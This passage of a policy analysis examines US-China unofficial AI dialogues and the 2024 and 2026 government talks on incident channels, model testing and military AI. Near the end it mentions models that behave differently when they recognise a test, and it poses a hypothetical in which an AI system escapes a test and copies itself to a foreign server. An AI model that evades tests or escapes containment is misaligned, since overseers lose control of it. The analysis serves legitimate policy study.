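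Companies can supply some of the missing knowledge. In May 2026 Xiao Qian interviewed three Chinese guests for Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode partly about whether Track 2 is "merely talking". One guest, Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute, discussed what industry's first-hand experience can add. Tsinghua introduces the guests as people with extensive Track 2 experience, yet Alibaba is on none of the participant lists compared earlier, which suggests that the lists understate how many Chinese companies take part. However, Fu directs a centre on AI governance and may know more about rules than about training models.

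Former officials' contacts also go out of date. Edelman reminded Hass that he had in effect run Xi's last state visit to the United States, in 2015. Many of the people Hass worked with then will have changed jobs or retired. Kahl left office more recently, but Donald Trump returned to the White House ten days after Kahl spoke at the January 2025 webinar.

Founders Pledge sees such changes partly as an advantage, because when a president loses an election, the officials who ran the talks can join an unofficial dialogue and continue the work until their party returns to power. But the people with the most recent knowledge usually belong to the party that just lost, as do most of their friends. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues already lean slightly liberal and recommends inviting more people from the right. It adds that Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through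 the Senate, so a dialogue that only Democrats trust may be relying on the party less able to get one approved.

### What each side means by "AI safety"

The participant who writes for Geopolitechs found that the Chinese mostly raised existing problems such as chip restrictions, while the Americans were preoccupied with frontier models, catastrophes and AI agents that might escape control. A Chinese participant may consider chip restrictions the most practical question about AI security, but an American can hear a complaint about them as a change of subject.

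The two sides also dispute who should lead the discussion. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States sets the terms when it has no federal law on AI, and think it should restrain its own companies first. Americans reply that California has rules for frontier developers and that existing consumer protection and cybersecurity law also covers AI. Other Chinese observers think Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when it is large.

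Some of the American suggestions were quite specific, including joint work on adversarial testing, biosecurity assessments and the permissions people give to AI agents. Some experts even proposed a built-in switch for shutting down a dangerous system. The published statements mention AI agents only in passing, so the private conversation seems to have gone further on that subject.

According to Geopolitechs, Chinese observers see trust as the biggest obstacle to such projects. Many doubt that the proposals are meant to protect both countries rather than slow China down, since Washington treats China as a rival and keeps tightening limits on chips. Compliance would also be hard to check, because letting foreigners inspect a model's code and training data could expose industrial or government secrets. Chinese observers also fear that Congress or a later president would undo an agreement, and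 that a deal between two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. In Lima, Sullivan gave them some reason to expect a reversal when he said he had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration about the nuclear statement.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, is more hopeful. He thinks talks on state behaviour in cyberspace went badly because nobody could verify what states did, so countries accused one another of breaking the rules. Common ground should be easier to find on AI safety, he argues, because the subject is more technical and nobody wants AI out of control. That may be true of research, but the Chinese objections to inspection suggest that verification will be a problem again as soon as the two countries try to enforce anything.

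At the Brookings webinar, Hass said his Chinese colleagues had been more doubtful that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributed this partly to philosophy. In her view, Chinese tradition treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, while Western thinkers more readily imagine a finished form of it. Philosophy can't be the whole explanation, because prominent Chinese scientists have signed warnings about very powerful AI. The dialogue was about national security and may have attracted more doubtful participants.

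### Who listens in Washington

Hass has heard scepticism about Track 2 inside government and since leaving it. Sullivan calls such talks valuable but sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on China's economy, likewise thinks they can't replace leadership by governments. Edelman doesn't disagree, saying Track 2 can never claim more access than official talks and can only hope to contribute better ideas.

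A more damaging criticism is that the people who attend these dialogues seldom meet Washington's policy mainstream. If so, their informal debriefs mostly reach friends who already favour talking to China. The Pentagon briefings before and after the Thailand meeting show that at least one group reached serving officials, but that was under Biden, whose administration was about to hold its own AI talks.

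Chinese observers worry about Congress, and few of the accounts by American participants mention briefing it. A dialogue that wanted to reach sceptics could start by inviting a former Republican congressional aide, who would know which parts of an agreement Congress was likely to attack.

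## What the official talks of 2024 and 2026 reveal

Official talks between the United States and China offer a rough test of the unofficial ones. If experts had covered the right subjects with the right people, the two governments should have arrived with matching agendas and delegations. But governments also choose delegates for their rank, or because one ministry has outmanoeuvred another, so how well the two sides matched may have had nothing to do with the experts.

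### Geneva, May 2024

According to Asia Society, two officials led the American side in Geneva: the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan says the Commerce Department also took part and believes no other agencies did.

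Diplomats from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. It also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the main economic planning agency and the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

China's delegation to Geneva included the bodies that write its AI rules. The US Commerce Department housed the government's AI safety institute, but neither account places the institute's testers at the talks, and Asia Society describes technical expertise there as "sorely lacking". The talks were therefore not a meeting of American engineers with Chinese diplomats, although the choice of leaders can make them look like one.

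The Americans and the Chinese wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Americans as looking for a specialised channel on safety, misuse and security. The Chinese treated the talks more like earlier ones on climate, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls. They also disagreed about whether the United Nations should lead on global rules. Both called the discussion constructive, but they agreed on no joint statement or project.

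Better preparation by outside experts would have solved only part of this. The two governments' interests conflict over chips, and a shared vocabulary can't change that. Experts could still have found a narrow subject for officials to work on despite that dispute. But they had little time to do this for frontier AI safety before the Geneva talks, because IDAIS had first met only seven months earlier and its Beijing red lines were two months old.

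The older Brookings–Tsinghua series had concentrated on national security, but neither of Sheehan's delegation lists includes a defence ministry. The unofficial groups had therefore done much of their preparation on a subject the official meeting was poorly staffed to discuss.

Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's post survived the change of administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing them with generalist diplomats and security staff instead of people with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. Staffing may have contributed, but the new administration's priorities are a simpler explanation. Geopolitechs found it lukewarm about a safety dialogue and more interested in chips and computing power, so a better-staffed channel might have lapsed too.

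### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement, but the White House at first made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, promising a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

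In the same interview, Bessent described Anthropic's Mythos model as a sudden jump in capability and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. This gives a competing explanation for the official interest, because a government that has just seen such a jump may not need academics to persuade it that the subject matters.

Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. About 18 weeks passed before Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they mainly discussed trade but also AI. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according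 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

At that meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. This was out of date by the next day, because both governments had announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November.

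The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still saying "AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

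Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for all AI. An official who assumed the usual meaning might think that a channel for "SI incidents" didn't cover an accident with an ordinary chatbot. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is meant to prevent this sort of confusion.

On 10 November Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

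It is unclear how much that agreement covers. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then to the launch of any "major military operation". The first version would affect a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. The exact wording will matter, as it did for the presidents' nuclear statement of 2024.

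The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, three days before the presidents met, but this time chip controls did not block the agreement. Keeping the two subjects apart seems to have worked, at least that week. The old argument about global AI rules continued. Trump opposed them in Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

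On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A better match, made by trade officials

The leaders of the two sides were much better matched in the 2026 talks than in those of 2024. Sheehan had suggested He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart because he runs economic relations with the United States and used to head the planning agency that now coordinates AI policy. He Lifeng did lead the Chinese side in New York.

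Unofficial AI dialogues deserve little credit for the AI talks between Bessent and He, which grew out of trade negotiations where the two had already come to know each other. This puts AI on the agenda of two powerful officials but ties it to trade, so the AI talks could stop if the tariff truce collapses.

It also leaves no agency clearly responsible for the technical work. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and that Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many agencies that want to be involved. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

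### The bodies that unofficial dialogues should reach

Sheehan's map of Chinese agencies and Asia Society's analysis of both bureaucracies help identify who could do that work. The table lists their descriptions alongside the participant lists and accounts discussed earlier. "Not shown" means that none of these sources records a serving member of the body at an unofficial meeting, though someone may have attended without being named.

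| Body | Knowledge or authority | Part in unofficial dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes binding AI rules and runs compulsory testing before release | Not shown |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI policy across ministries | Not shown |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on where the science is going | Not shown |
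| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supplies standards and testing through bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Two Academy staff signed the IDAIS Shanghai statement |
| Foreign ministry's arms control department | Coordinates AI policy within the ministry | Not shown |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links existing laboratories and experts | The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted IDAIS, and Xue Lan signed three statements |
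| **United States** | | |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests advanced models but can't block their release | Not shown |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Runs classified tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Not shown, though one of its laboratories, Sandia, has offered to help organise dialogues |
| National Security Agency | Knows offensive and defensive cyber operations | Not shown |
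| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy | Not shown |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Handles escalation and strategic stability | Not shown |

The table suggests that unofficial dialogues have reached China's technical institutions more visibly than America's. IDAIS has worked with several members of the Chinese safety association. Sheehan was told that the association comes under the planning commission, but he is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members, so meeting them doesn't amount to meeting a regulator.

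The Cyberspace Administration is probably the most valuable Chinese body to reach. Its early tests of AI models were mainly about political content, but over the past two years it and its subordinate bodies have turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and risks from AI agents. One of those bodies, the standards committee TC260, has a new working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become important. The regulator also has a direct line to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

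This is a general problem in China. Sheehan finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, and that powerful people often lack the experience to do so or don't want to. The Party's International Department, which hosts the Asia Society dialogue, isn't among the counterparts he recommends for AI. An American group can therefore meet very senior people in Beijing without meeting anyone who tests AI models.

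In Washington, CAISI has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, so it knows more about these models than most of the government does. But it is vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

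Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release, and it uses a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify. This adds another obstacle, because American testers can't tell Chinese experts where the threshold lies. Independent scientists could propose a public threshold, but the IDAIS statements don't yet include one.

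The nuclear agency's work is even less accessible. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. But they also developed safeguards with Anthropic, and other American developers are receiving the method through an industry group. A former laboratory scientist could discuss in general terms how such safeguards work, and that may be as close as an unofficial meeting can get to this expertise.

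### Links and resemblances

Most of the subjects that officials raised in 2026 had come up earlier in unofficial meetings. That by itself is weak evidence of influence.

| Official subject in 2026 | Earlier unofficial work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | IDAIS London statement on misuse, April 2026 | Resemblance only |
| Alerts about serious incidents | IDAIS in Venice, 2024; workshop in Shanghai, July 2025 | Resemblance, with later contact between participants and a state-media account |
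| Testing before release | Digital economy group, October 2025 | Resemblance, with contact between Bessent and the group's American organiser |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Brookings–Tsinghua series; the group that met in Thailand | Participants claim influence on the 2024 nuclear statement, but for 2026 there is only resemblance |

Cyberattacks and biological weapons both fit under misuse by non-state actors, and David Edelman described both as shared concerns in Brookings' July podcast. But the September announcements mention neither by name. They refer only to "risks and benefits", so the negotiators can discuss biological weapons but don't have to.

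The incident channel has the most suggestive history. On 12 May, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, a danger that participants in her dialogue with Brookings had worked through in crisis exercises. Four months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

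But Bessent made the official proposal, so unofficial talks could only have led to it by influencing American officials, none of whom has publicly traced the idea to an unofficial meeting. The idea could also have come from nuclear hotlines, a familiar model. Experts such as Xiao may instead have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept, which it did within days.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is an article about the November round by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天. The writer spoke to core participants in Track 2 dialogues, organisations that shuttle between the two countries, and someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article gives three directions for the talks: agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and give China and other countries a full voice in the discussion.

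It isn't clear which of these people supplied the three directions. The article shows that Track 2 participants and negotiators were talking to the same journalist, and perhaps thinking along the same lines, but not that the participants put anything on the official agenda.

Bessent's remarks on testing are a similar case. He made them in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had published its group's call for compatible testing methods a year earlier. He may have read that document, or his staff may have thought of testing without it. The speech at least shows that the organisers of one unofficial series can get a hearing from the leader of the official talks.

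### What experts want next

In 2026 most experts made their requests to governments, but several of those requests would suit an unofficial meeting better. Xiao asked for parallel exercises on AI risks and for work on terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. He also proposed extending the principle of human control to Britain, France and Russia.

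Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to exchange methods for testing models, detecting deepfakes and reporting incidents. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, she insisted that China would not join a review system that the United States had designed alone. An unofficial group can meet this condition more easily than a regulator, by having each delegation write half of a test procedure before anyone proposes it officially.

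American experts made similarly modest proposals at a Brookings event in October. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited or already public information about incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for now and prefers standards and guidelines. Chan also thinks that official approval from Beijing matters a great deal, which suggests that Track 2 dialogues may struggle to make progress without it.

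Abiri wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that California could build trust and try out rules first. Organisers who focus only on Washington could easily overlook state legislators like him.

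Sheehan's questions at the Brookings event are the most relevant to whether company engineers should join. He wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can contain them. Most people who can answer these questions work for AI companies or for government testers such as CAISI.

Earlier calls for wider participation asked in general terms for industry or technical experts, so a company could meet a request for industry participants by sending a policy director. Organisers who want an engineer need to ask for one and say what they expect the engineer to discuss.

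*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say official talks can give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese companies can read this, and they might reasonably keep their best engineers away from an unofficial meeting to avoid revealing the same kind of information.

An exercise on the incident channel would reduce the problem, because it can use an invented model. Suppose an American system escapes from a test and copies itself to a rented server in China. An engineer notices odd traffic, a manager and a lawyer decide whether to tell the government, and an official decides whether to use the channel. The Chinese official who receives the alert then has to find the company that owns the server and get one of its engineers to shut the copy down. If only diplomats take part, they will probably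 start with the alert and miss the hours the American company spent deciding whether to report anything.
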